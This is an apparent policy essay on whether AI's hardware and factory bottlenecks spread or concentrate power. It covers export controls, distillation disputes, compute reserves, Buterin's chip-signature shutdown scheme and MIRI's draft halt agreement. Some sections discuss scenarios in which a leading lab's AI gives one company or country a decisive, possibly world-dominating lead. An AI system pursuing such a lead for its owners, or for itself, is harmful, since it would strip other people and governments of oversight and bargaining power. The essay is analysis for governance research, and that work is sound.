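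In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. By 2026 nine had them. The number stayed lower partly because many countries relied on American protection or decided that they didn't need a bomb. The controls also slowed the other countries and gave inspectors and diplomats decades to work in.

They also preserved the position of the countries that already had weapons. The five recognized powers promised to negotiate disarmament, but all five still have nuclear arsenals. In return, the other members got a right to peaceful nuclear technology, which is hard to separate from military technology. To make one kilogram of uranium enriched to 90%, a typical plant starts with about 218 kilograms of natural uranium. By the time the uranium is enriched to 5%, enough for a power station, only 19 kilograms are left and about 70% of the enrichment work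 is done.

EUV lithography machines resemble uranium enrichment plants in that few organizations can build them and rivals can't easily copy them. This is one reason people propose governing AI through its hardware. But the amount of material needed for a bomb depends mostly on physics and has changed fairly little, while better software keeps reducing the compute needed for a given AI capability. Companies also buy AI chips by the million for ordinary business, so inspectors would have far more to watch.

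Chips are easier to control than enriched uranium in one respect, because they become outdated within several years and a country that can't get new ones falls behind. Enriched uranium keeps practically forever, so a country with a stockpile can stop producing it and still have its bombs.

### When does scarcity concentrate power?

| Scarce input | Could users bypass it? | Who could withhold it? | Did law require sharing? |
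|---|---|---|---|
| Oil transport | Yes, by pipeline, but Standard soon owned most of the pipelines | A few railroads, then mainly Standard | Partly, from 1887 |
| St. Louis crossings | Not for decades | 14 railroads acting together | Yes, from 1912 |
| Coal | Increasingly, with oil, imports and stocks | Hundreds of thousands of workers | No |
| Material for nuclear weapons | Yes, for a determined government | One government, later a few | Only for peaceful uses |

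Who gained depended mostly on how many people could withhold the input. Coal was the only one of the four inputs that large numbers of ordinary workers could stop, and the only one that gave power to people who had little before. Where a few companies or governments controlled the input, they kept the benefits until someone found a way around it or a court stepped in.

Ways around a bottleneck usually helped those who were already powerful, because they could pay for them. Standard Oil could afford pipelines and the Soviet Union could afford reactors, but the city of St. Louis couldn't afford the approaches to its own bridge. In AI, Google and Amazon can afford to design their own chips instead of relying on Nvidia's, but startups usually can't.

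A legal right of access was the most reliable help for outsiders who couldn't build a bypass, but it came late. The St. Louis railroads waited more than six years for a ruling, which is probably longer than the current chip shortage will last. A rule written before a shortage, like the pipeline law of 1906, could take effect sooner, but it would also have to stop owners from using minimum orders to exclude small customers.

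By these conditions, EUV machines and advanced chip factories are the stages of the AI supply chain most likely to concentrate power. No one is likely to find an equally good alternative to either this decade, one company dominates each stage, and no general law requires either company to serve every customer. Rented compute is less likely to concentrate power, because a rich lab can build its own data center if it can get the chips.

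The companies in this chain depend on one another, which limits what any of them can do alone. In St. Louis, though, competing railroads found it more profitable to share control of the crossings than to fight over them, and when Rock Island became a serious threat, they made it a partner. Nvidia, the cloud companies and the leading labs already have investments in one another and multi-year contracts. If they acted together, their ability to block one another would no longer protect anyone outside the chain.

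## Does AI progress that needs factories spread power or concentrate it?

Forethought expects AI's physical bottlenecks to spread power, because a leader that needs new chips and factories also needs the many companies and countries that supply them. On this view, power becomes most concentrated if AI meets no physical bottlenecks. This differs from earlier industries, where a scarce input usually gave power to the few who owned it.

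### Three ways AI could speed up its own progress

An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration of AI progress driven by AI's own work. Forethought describes two feedback loops that could contribute to one, in addition to the software loop. In the chip design loop, AI takes over the research of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, and the better chips run more AI. In the chip production loop, robots directed by AI build and run the chip factories and mine the raw materials.

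Forethought expects AI to automate software research before chip research, and chip production last. Software research is entirely virtual, and the labs can collect data on how their own staff do it. Chip research depends on specialists who don't work at AI labs and who pass on their skills from master to apprentice. Chip production requires advanced robots. Each loop would keep running when the next one started, which leaves three likely combinations:

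| What AI has to improve | Longest delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Who controls it | Countries most involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software only | About 3 months, to train a new model | 50% | Owners of existing chips and the best algorithms | US |
| Software and chip design | Many months, to adapt factories and make the new chips | 75% | Owners of chips and algorithms, with indirect influence for chip suppliers | US, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, Netherlands |
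| Software, chip design and chip production | Years, to build new fabs | 90% | Owners of chips, algorithms, the chip supply chain and much of heavy industry | US and its allies, China, the Gulf states and many others |

Forethought calls these probabilities very rough. They apply once AI does all the relevant work, and they leave out obstacles such as regulation and war. The chance rises down the table partly because the loops add to each other, and partly because doubling the resources for chip research has historically led to about five doublings in the computing power a dollar buys. Chip production could accelerate because twice as many robots can build twice as many new ones, so if the robots also improved their own technology, doubling their number would more than double what they build.

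A need for factories spreads power only if it starts to limit AI progress before anyone has gained a decisive lead. In one of Forethought's scenarios, software improvements raise effective compute about 1,000-fold and then run out, so further progress has to wait for chips and factories. In another, software improves at least a million-fold within months, and the resulting AI then finds faster ways to build factories. By the time the leader in that scenario needed ASML or a mining company, it might be so far ahead that those companies had little choice about the terms.

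The table also counts countries, and a country's influence can depend on very few people. The Netherlands is on the list mainly because of ASML, and Taiwan mainly because of TSMC. Adding chip design to the software loop would therefore give a say to perhaps a dozen more companies. Only the loop that includes chip production involves industries with many owners and workers.

### How fast could machines build more machines?

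A need for factories matters less if factories can soon multiply without people. An industrial explosion is rapid growth of physical production once AI and robots can build more factories and robots without human labor. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) divides it into three stages:

- AI directs human workers. Better workers, better-run companies and a move from office jobs to manual ones could together raise physical output about tenfold.
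- Robots replace the workers. With today's physical technology, their number might double about once a year. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years.
- Very small machines build almost anything. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so Forethought thinks machines might eventually double in days or weeks.

Forethought expects all this to start later than the software loop and to go more slowly at first. A lab can run millions of copies of a new AI system as soon as it finishes training it, but building millions of robots would take years even with a perfect design.

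The most detailed estimate for the robot stage is in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. Binder used the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. From these he calculated the fastest rate at which all the industries could expand together if robots and AI did the work and technology otherwise stayed the same. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the input-output method in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used it to predict US steel demand in 1950 to within a couple of percentage points.

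A simplified example shows why this rate is so high. Suppose an automated economy has 100 units of machines and buildings. Each year they make 90 units more than they use up in materials and energy, and 10 of those replace what wears out. If the economy reinvests the other 80, and new machines start work immediately, it doubles in about 10 months. Today, people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and most investment replaces worn-out equipment. Building many more factories would be pointless because there would be nobody to work in them.

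Binder concludes that physical output would double roughly every year, so a country with a two-year head start would produce four times as much as its rival. The advantage is smaller under less favorable assumptions. Binder's more detailed posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* and *Part 2*, give growth rates for several cases, from which the last column follows:

| Automated economy | Doubling time | Output with a two-year head start, relative to the rival's |
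|---|---|---|
| Factories run almost nonstop | 10–11 months | Nearly 5 times |
| Binder's round figure | 12 months | 4 times |
| Factories keep today's hours | 15 months | 3 times |
| People consume half of output | 20 months | 2.3 times |
| Robots and compute cost ten times as much, at today's hours | Just over 2 years | Almost 2 times |

The estimate is weakest on chips. Binder assumes that a server costing $425,000, including its share of the data center, could replace over 100 workers. The number of workers comes from a rough estimate of the brain's computing power, whose plausible range spans a factor of 10,000. If AI workers needed 100 times as much compute, the same server would replace only one or two people.

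A reader of Part 1 argued that doubling advanced chip production every year could be the hardest step. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, and that starting more projects at once could make up for long lead times. He added that the question needed more work. The reader's worry is well founded for the next several years, since new fabs take four or five years and all of them need ASML's machines.

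Binder's calculation also starts from AI that can do any human job. It shows that an industrial explosion is possible but shows very little about how likely one is, as someone commented when sharing *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Moorhouse's interview with Binder.

### The years when many suppliers matter

Even with capable AI, an automated economy would take years to build, because the US now makes plenty of consumer goods but few robots or machine tools. In Part 2's model of the transition, energy production would double in 4.3 years and then again in another 2.3 if factories ran nonstop, the country invested half its output and construction delays averaged six months. Binder uses energy as a measure of the whole economy because everything needs it and it is one of the slowest sectors to expand.

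During those first four years or so, people who own or run existing industry would have a lot to sell. Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers. Prices of physical goods would rise, and factories might employ more people.

Many of these factories are outside the country that leads in AI. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson imagines American AI systems telling German workers how to make advanced robots in German factories. The German factory owners might keep most of the profit if several AI companies compete for the work, but a company with the only good AI can charge monopoly prices and take most of it. A need for factories therefore spreads income much more widely if the AI industry is already competitive.

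The German government could tax the production in either case, but it might not be able to say no. ASML's position is stronger, and it also depends on competition between labs. In a discussion of the essay, Davidson argued that if a second lab were six months behind the leader, ASML could reject a bad offer and wait for the second lab to catch up. A reader replied that a lab with superintelligent AI could buy ASML, or pay ASML's suppliers to help it build its own machines. Davidson thought building them would still take many months, because ASML's plants contain many years of work by its suppliers.

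There would be enough factory and construction workers to stop production, as coal miners once did. But the miners worked out of their managers' sight, whereas Forethought imagines workers wearing cameras and microphones so that AI can monitor and instruct them in real time. AI that can guide an inexperienced worker through a job also makes strikers easier to replace.

### Would rulers still need their citizens?

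Over time, an automated economy would buy less and less from the people outside it. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* points out that a mining company without employees needs no offices, lunches, payroll systems or trucks with cabs. Some tasks might take longer to automate. But Binder calculates that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, because people who had lost their other tasks could do the remaining ones. For the same reason, the people doing those tasks would have little bargaining power.

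Binder argues that robot factories would weaken citizens' hold over their governments. Rulers have needed people to pay taxes and fight, which has given them a reason to listen. A government with robot factories could get its income and weapons from machines instead. Binder warns that "full automation could make every state a petrostate," comparing this to countries where rulers live off oil revenue and can ignore their people.

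*Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* describes a similar explanation for the rise and fall of earlier democracies, one standard story in which political systems follow the dominant military technology. In the post's example, autocracies could more easily supply heavily trained armored horsemen. Armies of riflemen, by contrast, needed large numbers of ordinary people, and robot armies would need hardly anyone.

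The comparison with oil states supports a weaker conclusion than Binder's. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. Oil revenue seems most dangerous where institutions are weak when it arrives. But a Norwegian government that tried to rule without consent would still need police officers, soldiers and officials to obey it. Machines that replaced these people would remove that safeguard, which oil revenue leaves in place.

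Citizens would have the most influence over who owns and commands the machines while the economy still depends on human work. If Binder's transition estimates are right, that period could last only a few years once AI can do every job. Binder doesn't consider the outcome inevitable, and estimates that within a decade or so of full automation everyone could live as well as a wealthy American does now.

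### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could come to produce nearly everything, without attacking anyone. Economies today grow at a fairly steady rate, so a large economy stays about the same multiple of a small one. After full automation, growth could speed up over time, because an economy could turn its output into more workers, who would also improve the technology. Davidson illustrates this with the equation

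Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k is a constant. The larger Y₀ is, the sooner the bottom of the fraction approaches zero and output soars.

Suppose the leader's economy starts 50% larger than its rival's. At today's growth rate of about 3%, the leader is 14 years ahead. If both economies follow the same accelerating path, the leader stays 14 years ahead, but the ratio between their sizes grows. Once economies double every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, so the leader's economy is 128 times as large as its rival's.

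This depends on technology continuing to improve. In Binder's economy, where technology doesn't improve, growth never speeds up, so a two-year head start remains a fourfold lead. Forethought estimates from past cost trends that the number of robots would have to double one to five times before their growth rate doubled. The equation is also an extreme case, because its output becomes infinite at a definite date. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that this can happen only if the time each trip around the feedback loop takes shrinks rapidly toward zero, which is much harder to achieve with factories than with software. But Davidson's argument requires only doubling times that are short compared with the leader's head start, not infinite growth.

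#### What the leader would need

Trade makes it harder for one country to pull ahead. The US produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if all the other countries traded with each other, they would form an economy three times as large and grow faster. Davidson concludes that to pull ahead, a country, or a group of countries that trade together, has to start with more than half of world output.

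Davidson thinks AI could plausibly lift the US above that level. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, and a similar rise relative to everyone else would take the US to about 70%. The precedent is weak, because Britain's share rose from only 1% to 8%. A bloc is more plausible, since the US and its allies already produce more than half of world output.

The leader would also have to give up some trade. No country can make advanced chips alone, and Davidson supposes that a sudden break might cut everyone's output to a third of its previous level. A country whose output doubled every year would recover in about 19 months, so a determined government might accept the loss. It might instead separate from other economies gradually.

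Davidson finds the spread of technology the most convincing obstacle. Countries that are behind can copy what the leader had to invent, as Japan and China did in the 20th century. To prevent this, the US government would have to stop its own companies from selling AI services and robots abroad, even though those sales would make the country richer. Davidson thinks this would take a large, coordinated effort. A small group that had seized power might make that effort, or a US-led bloc might, by extending today's export controls to keep AI from authoritarian countries.

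Part of a bloc that succeeded could then outgrow the rest of it. If 51 people out of 100 can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could prevent this within an alliance and a government could prevent it within a country. But a government that depends on a few owners of machines may not be able to stop them from outgrowing everyone else, and the gap between countries would then become a gap between people.

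#### Could the others catch up?

One reader objected that rivals would copy the leader's technology too slowly. If AI made that technology advance 100 times as fast as normal, a six-month lead would equal 50 years of ordinary progress, and any product rivals copied would already be obsolete. Davidson agreed that this could happen while the software loop was running fast, and that rivals using AI six months behind the frontier might not keep up.

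But software progress must eventually slow down. Davidson replied that once it did, other countries would soon have AI about as good as the leader's. If building up industry still took many years, they would have time to catch up.

Binder's transition estimates support Davidson on this point. If energy output takes about four years to double, a leader whose rivals get equally good AI six months later will have expanded its industry only a little by then. Even in a mature automated economy that doubles every year, output grows by a factor of 1.4 in six months. To outgrow the world, the leader would need to keep its AI advantage for years or find a way to build fast enough to double output within a few months.

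Outgrowing the rest of the world is even harder for a single company than for a country. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of physical capital. Davidson supposes that a company with a monopoly on the best AI acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and then has nine months before rivals catch up. To overtake the rest of the world in that time, it would have to double its capital about once a month. At one doubling a year, it would need almost nine years. Davidson first bet against a company managing this, then came to see it as more plausible, because AI would be much better at designing fast-growing factories after a software explosion. A company would also find it easier than a country to refuse trades that helped its rivals.

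A larger economy also doesn't guarantee control over others. One critic pointed out that the US economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet nuclear weapons prevent the US from dominating either. Davidson called this an oversight in the essay, but expected an enormous economic lead to bring technology that could eventually defeat a nuclear deterrent. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss how an economy twice the size of its rival's could have the equivalent of a 30-year lead in technology. Until someone can reliably destroy or intercept a rival's nuclear weapons, nuclear deterrence limits how much control industrial growth can bring.

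### Do authoritarian states build faster?

A country can lead in AI and still fall behind in industry. Forethought suggests that China or the Gulf states could do well in an explosion that needs factories, because they are willing and able to expand industry quickly, and that authoritarian states might generally have an advantage. Binder also expects competition to favor permissive governments, because if one country restricted automated factories, companies would build them elsewhere, and the country that allowed them would soon be far richer.

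Historical evidence gives this some support. *Regimes and Industrialization* (Gerring, Gjerløw and Knutsen, 2020) analyzes up to 200 years of data from most of the world's countries. Its model compares two similar, harsh autocracies, one of which becomes about as democratic as 1950s Britain while the other doesn't change. The model predicts that fifteen years later, the country that stayed autocratic will carry about 49% more rail freight, use more energy, and have a manufacturing share of the economy about 3 percentage points higher. The result for iron and steel points the same way but could be due to chance.

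Gerring and colleagues give three reasons. Autocrats depend on narrow elites, who gain most from subsidies to particular industries. Autocrats also have more to fear from wars and uprisings, so they want the railways and steelworks that support an army. And they can use force against people who object to losing their land or homes.

More industry doesn't necessarily mean more wealth. Gerring and colleagues cite Mao's Great Leap Forward as an industrialization drive that probably damaged long-term growth. Economist Daron Acemoglu and colleagues found that countries that became democratic had about 20% higher GDP after 25 years than they would have had otherwise, according to Dizikes (2019). Autocracies dominate lists of the fastest growth over a decade, but The Loop's *Playing the long game* points out that they tend to be poorer and so have more room to catch up.

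For an industrial explosion, though, factories and power plants may matter more than GDP. Some of what democracies do better, such as educating workers, would also matter less if AI supplied the skills. *Part 2* makes it possible to estimate how much an autocrat's methods would help. The table shows how long energy output takes to double for the first time, with factories running nonstop:

| Share of output invested | Six-month construction delays | One-year construction delays |
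|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 50% | 4.3 years | 5.8 years |
| 70% | 4.1 years | 5.7 years |

A government that forced its people to save 70% instead of 50% would gain almost nothing, because the industries that make machines couldn't expand any faster. Building faster helps more than saving more. A state that invested 70% and built in six months could double its energy output before one that invested 30% and took a year, even if it started two years later. China could therefore get advanced AI later than the US and still become the larger industrial power.

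Companies in democracies can also build quickly when they want to, as xAI did with Colossus. Binder expects an arms race to raise investment everywhere. Ferguson's *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026) argues that American and European military power will depend on whether they can reverse a severe decline in their industry and defense production. If they can't, the US may still have an advantage in space. In November 2026, Forethought discussed whether this advantage could make up for China pulling ahead on Earth, since SpaceX could give the US about 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is in use.

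If authoritarian states do have an advantage, a need for factories could spread power among more countries but give more of it to governments that answer to very few people. A software explosion could concentrate power more, in a single American company, but that company would start out subject to elections, courts and a free press. The need for suppliers would protect other countries for perhaps four years after AI could do every job, and longer if chips stayed scarce, but it would do much less to protect people from their own governments.

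## Can governments use the bottlenecks to gain time?

If governments controlled access to scarce AI hardware, they could choose when to slow AI down and when to let it speed up again, which an ordinary shortage doesn't allow. They could also choose whom to slow down, and some people worry that this would concentrate power.

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, give four reasons why governments can regulate AI more easily through hardware than through data, algorithms or researchers:

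- Hardware is detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws over 25 megawatts before counting networking and cooling, and a site that large needs permits and a power connection.
- It is excludable. Any number of people can use the same algorithm, but two users can't both have the full capacity of one chip, and its owner can disconnect either of them.
- It is countable. Inspectors can count chips and look up how fast each one is. Nobody can measure the talent of a research team that precisely.
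- Few firms make it. Each item that nuclear supplier countries control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some stages of the chip supply chain have only one.

Each advantage has limits. A satellite can find a data center but can't show what its chips are computing. Customs officers have more trouble detecting chips than uranium because chips aren't radioactive. Anyone who downloads or steals a trained model can run it on far fewer chips than it took to train it.

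### Could a government simply ration chips?

The crudest way to gain time would be to cap how many AI chips companies can make each year. Sastry and colleagues point out that this would raise prices and hurt users who already struggle to afford compute. A deliberate shortage would favor rich buyers just as an accidental one would. Chipmakers would also have less reason to build new fabs.

A compute reserve would avoid some of these problems. A government, or several together, would buy most of the advanced chips at the market price and release them gradually. In one example, customers receive half of what they ordered, and the reserve holds the rest for at least six months. If the world's compute would otherwise triple in a year, holding back half of the new chips would limit the growth to a doubling. Assuming that progress keeps pace with compute growth, AI would then advance at 63% of its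 usual speed, a delay of about four and a half months per year.

Chipmakers would still get paid for every chip, so they would keep building fabs. But the reserve would also raise chip prices, and its managers would decide which companies could grow. Sastry and colleagues describe control over the pace of a whole field as a sweeping power, "one that society rarely entrusts to policymakers". They also warn that governments could use their control of compute to violate civil liberties or entrench authoritarian rule.

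### How much time do US export controls gain?

The US has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent such chips in other countries. On November 19, 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved to close this gap. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers now need a license for chips going to data centers that provide significant compute to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold for significant compute is roughly 760 H100s. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a license.

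The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt if their suppliers report the sales. An American hyperscaler can therefore expand in Malaysia without a license, while a Malaysian cloud company has to apply for one.

Smuggling has weakened the controls. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026, for SemiAnalysis) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. Part of the evidence is trade statistics. China reports 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports shipping there, because China records a server's country of origin and Taiwan records the country it ships to. Servers that arrive through Indonesia and Malaysia are worth $350,000–450,000 each on average, which suggests that many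 contain AI chips. The gap also includes ordinary servers that China can legally buy, so it doesn't measure smuggling directly.

Chinese companies officially owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or about 1 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That excludes smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. At the power draw of typical AI chips in 2025, 1.5 gigawatts would power about 2 million more. This would be a large addition for China, but if the world's stock tripled again in 2026, those 2 million would be only 3 or 4% of the total.

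#### What is a tenfold gap worth?

The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, has projected a tenfold gap in compute between the leading American and Chinese labs. We can convert such a gap into time with a simple model. Suppose labs in both countries use equally good software, which triples what each chip can do every year, and both quadruple their compute. Effective compute then grows 12-fold a year, and a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute is about 11 months behind. The table also shows what happens if compute grows by only 36% a year, as it might after 2028:

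| Compute of the leading Chinese project | US lead if compute grows fourfold a year | US lead if compute grows 36% a year |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the leading US lab's | 11 months | 20 months |
| A fifth | 8 months | 14 months |
| About 60% | 2–3 months | 4–5 months |

The first column of results is close to what observers report. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts the American lead at six to nine months and its compute advantage at about seven to one. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also mentions a gap of up to nine months. Export controls don't explain the whole lead, since Wang also points to American labs' higher revenue and ability to attract talent.

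If China had pooled all the compute its companies officially owned at the end of 2025, the combined project would have had about 60% as much compute as OpenAI (last row). AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that a country's total compute matters less than how much of it is concentrated in one project. American export controls therefore give China a reason to put its AI industry under central control.

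Export controls also give China a reason to make its own chips. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the largest source of AI computing power in China, at least by the chips' rated speed. Sastry and colleagues warned in 2024 that controls could eventually lead to a separate supply chain. If that happens, the US and its allies will lose their best means of slowing Chinese AI, including in an emergency.

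#### The dispute over distillation

Chinese labs can also catch up by distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026) reports that in September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid using it to build competing models. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026) reports that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. One US official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

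If the US official is right, stopping distillation could lengthen the American lead more than further chip controls would. It would also let American labs slow down while losing less of their lead, because Chinese labs would have fewer new models to copy. But to stop distillation, labs would have to watch their customers more closely, and they might keep their best models from more people.

#### Who uses the time?

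A longer American lead gives people more time to make AI safe only if American labs slow down. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that they can do so without losing their main advantage, which is having nine times as much compute rather than being a few months ahead. A lab that gave up its lead to work on safety would keep its chips and could use them to run more AI researchers and experiments than its rivals when it resumed. Parrack considers several ways this could fail, including China pooling its compute and export controls breaking down.

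Anthropic has urged the US not to make it easier for China to catch up, arguing that democracies should lead in AI. It also has a commercial interest in weaker Chinese competitors. Kyle Chan (2026), of the Brookings Institution, testified to Congress that Chinese policymakers aren't trying to build AGI. If he is right, American labs could slow down with less risk than Anthropic's argument implies. But a government's goals can change quickly once a rival shows what is possible.

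For now, the controls leave a few American officials with a lot of discretion. BIS (2026) says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the November rule. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reports that the rule came out in the same week as President Trump's planned visit to China, while the administration was divided over chip sales. Officials who can tighten the rules this way could also relax them in exchange for something unrelated to AI safety.

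### Could the world switch off most of its AI chips?

In *d/acc*, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2025) objects to export controls because they depend on trusting one side and not the other. He would start by making people legally liable for harm that AI causes. If that weren't enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment.

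Every new industrial AI chip would contain a secure component that lets it run only if it receives a signature each week from each of three international bodies. At least one of the bodies would have no military ties. The same signatures would work for every chip, so the bodies couldn't shut down only one company or exempt one army. Consumer devices would keep working, so the aim is to cut available computing power by 90–99% rather than 100%.

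We can estimate the delay from the finding that a tenfold cut in a lab's compute would make takeoff about six times slower. For a 99% cut, the table applies that estimate twice, which is much more speculative:

| Cut lasting two years | Slowdown | Progress during the cut, at the pace of a lab with frozen compute | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 times (range 3.5–8) | 4 months (3–7) | 20 months (17–21) |
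| 99% | About 36 times | About 20 days | Just over 23 months |

Over two years, a tenfold cut in compute would limit a lab to about the progress it would make in four months with all its existing chips and no new ones. These figures assume that every lab keeps a tenth of its compute. But Buterin's scheme would treat all new chips equally, so a lab that owned only new chips would lose all its compute, while a lab with older chips that lack the component could keep working.

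The older chips also determine how soon the scheme could work. If the world's stock of compute keeps tripling every year, new chips will make up 90% of it about two years after the component becomes compulsory. If chip production slows, this could take until the old chips wear out, which could be up to five years. A shortage would therefore make governments wait longer before they could use this method to impose a pause.

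#### Three bodies with a veto

Requiring all three signatures makes it easy to stop AI and hard to keep it running. Suppose that in a crisis each body has a 10% chance of making the wrong decision, independently of the others:

| Signatures needed | Chips stop when they should keep running | Chips keep running when they should stop |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 27% | 0.1% |
| Any two | 2.8% | 2.8% |

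Buterin's version is better if failing to stop would be a far worse mistake than stopping unnecessarily. But a single body could then shut down most of the world's AI by withholding its signature, and the threat alone would give it a great deal of influence. That influence would grow as hospitals, banks and power grids came to depend on AI. The three bodies' errors might not be independent, because one powerful government could pressure all of them.

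Buterin expects a year of focused preparation to achieve far more than a year of complacency. Safety researchers would lose their compute too, so the cut would mostly help safety research that needs few chips. When the signatures resumed, all the old chips would become usable again at the same time, along with any made in the meantime.

Coinlive quotes a critic who called the idea naive unless it was enforced by the military. Buterin agreed that it would be very difficult but said the same is true of almost every proposal for dealing with powerful AI. He also considers it a stopgap, because he expects that what takes a supercomputer today will run on a laptop in about five years.

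### What would an agreement to stop require?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to prevent superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, has drafted a much longer halt. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the US and China that would limit training runs by how many operations they use. The last column shows how long a run would take on 16 H100s working at 30% of their maximum speed:

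| Size of training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10²² operations | No approval needed | Up to 24 days |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Needs approval and monitoring | 24 days to 6.7 years |
| Over 10²⁴ | Banned | Over 6.7 years |

Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, together outside a monitored site. An owner with that many chips could secretly exceed the lower limit within a month but would need years to reach the upper one. Intelligence agencies and police would find existing chips through sales records, power consumption, inspections and whistleblowers. Inspectors would check the chips in person until engineers had developed tamper-resistant ways to check them remotely.

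People could keep using existing models, but developers couldn't train new ones at anything like the current scale. Even training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times as many operations as the upper limit would allow.

#### Why the draft also limits research

If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, then after five years a run at the upper limit could achieve what would take 243 times as much compute today. Efficiency can also jump suddenly because of a single discovery. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer design alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold. They therefore want to ban research that leads toward superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect, while allowing work on narrower systems such as self-driving cars.

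Perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned research, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. This is probably the most intrusive part of the plan, because governments can't check what researchers are thinking about without watching them, whereas counting chips reveals little about anyone's opinions.

#### How long could it hold?

The time gained from a halt depends on which countries take part. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the US and China stopped but didn't enforce the limits elsewhere, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years. If nearly every country took part, the halt could last for decades, which is how long they think alignment research might need.

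A country that left the agreement could move quickly, because the chips would still exist. Scher and colleagues mention a stricter plan that would dismantle the chips and the factories that make them. Rebuilding might take a decade or more, which would give other countries time to respond. They chose the milder version because governments would be more likely to accept it and people could keep using today's AI.

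AI progress has also made the draft harder to apply. It mainly controls training, but Scher and colleagues warn that governments would also have to control how models are used once AI could do much of AI research. Anthropic estimates that Claude already leads about a quarter of the company's research and development, so a halt that began now might need to restrict what companies do with models they already have. That would require much closer monitoring of ordinary customers.

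Control would rest with a council that starts with only the US and China and could later add others. Violators would face sanctions and, if those failed, other efforts to disrupt their projects. Smaller countries would have to accept limits they had little part in setting. Scher and colleagues defend the small council, arguing that it could adapt more quickly and reflects which countries lead in AI. Another difficulty, suggested by the postwar negotiations over the Baruch Plan, is that rivals may agree on the danger but each still want the other to give something up first.

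### Does restricting access make AI more dangerous?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against nonproliferation, meaning policies that try to keep powerful AI in few hands. They argue that it concentrates power in whoever keeps access and creates single points of failure. If most people rely on a handful of models, one flaw can affect all of them. They prefer to make society more resilient, with many independent defenses that limit the damage when an AI system fails or someone misuses it.

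The disagreement is about how far the harm from a single failure would spread. If each AI lab has a 2% chance per year of a serious failure, the yearly chance of at least one failure is 2% with one lab and nearly 10% with five independent labs. If the harm depends on how many people use the failed system, five equal labs are safer than one, because the average harm is the same but the worst case is much milder. But if one failure anywhere could cause a global catastrophe, five labs are almost five times as dangerous.

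Scher and colleagues believe that a single superintelligent system could be catastrophic wherever it was built, and that some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, may be too hard to defend against. They also reply that an unregulated race would concentrate power more than their agreement would, because the race might leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence, while the agreement would keep everyone from building it. Buterin's all-or-nothing signatures would similarly limit the concentration of power, because no government or company could keep its new chips running while everyone else's stopped.

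The objection is most persuasive against export controls and licenses, which leave some companies with access that others lack. It is weaker against a limit that applies to everyone. But even an equal limit needs inspectors, records of who owns chips and a way to shut the chips off, all of which a later government could use for other purposes. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and shared international control.

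### Which safeguards would limit abuse?

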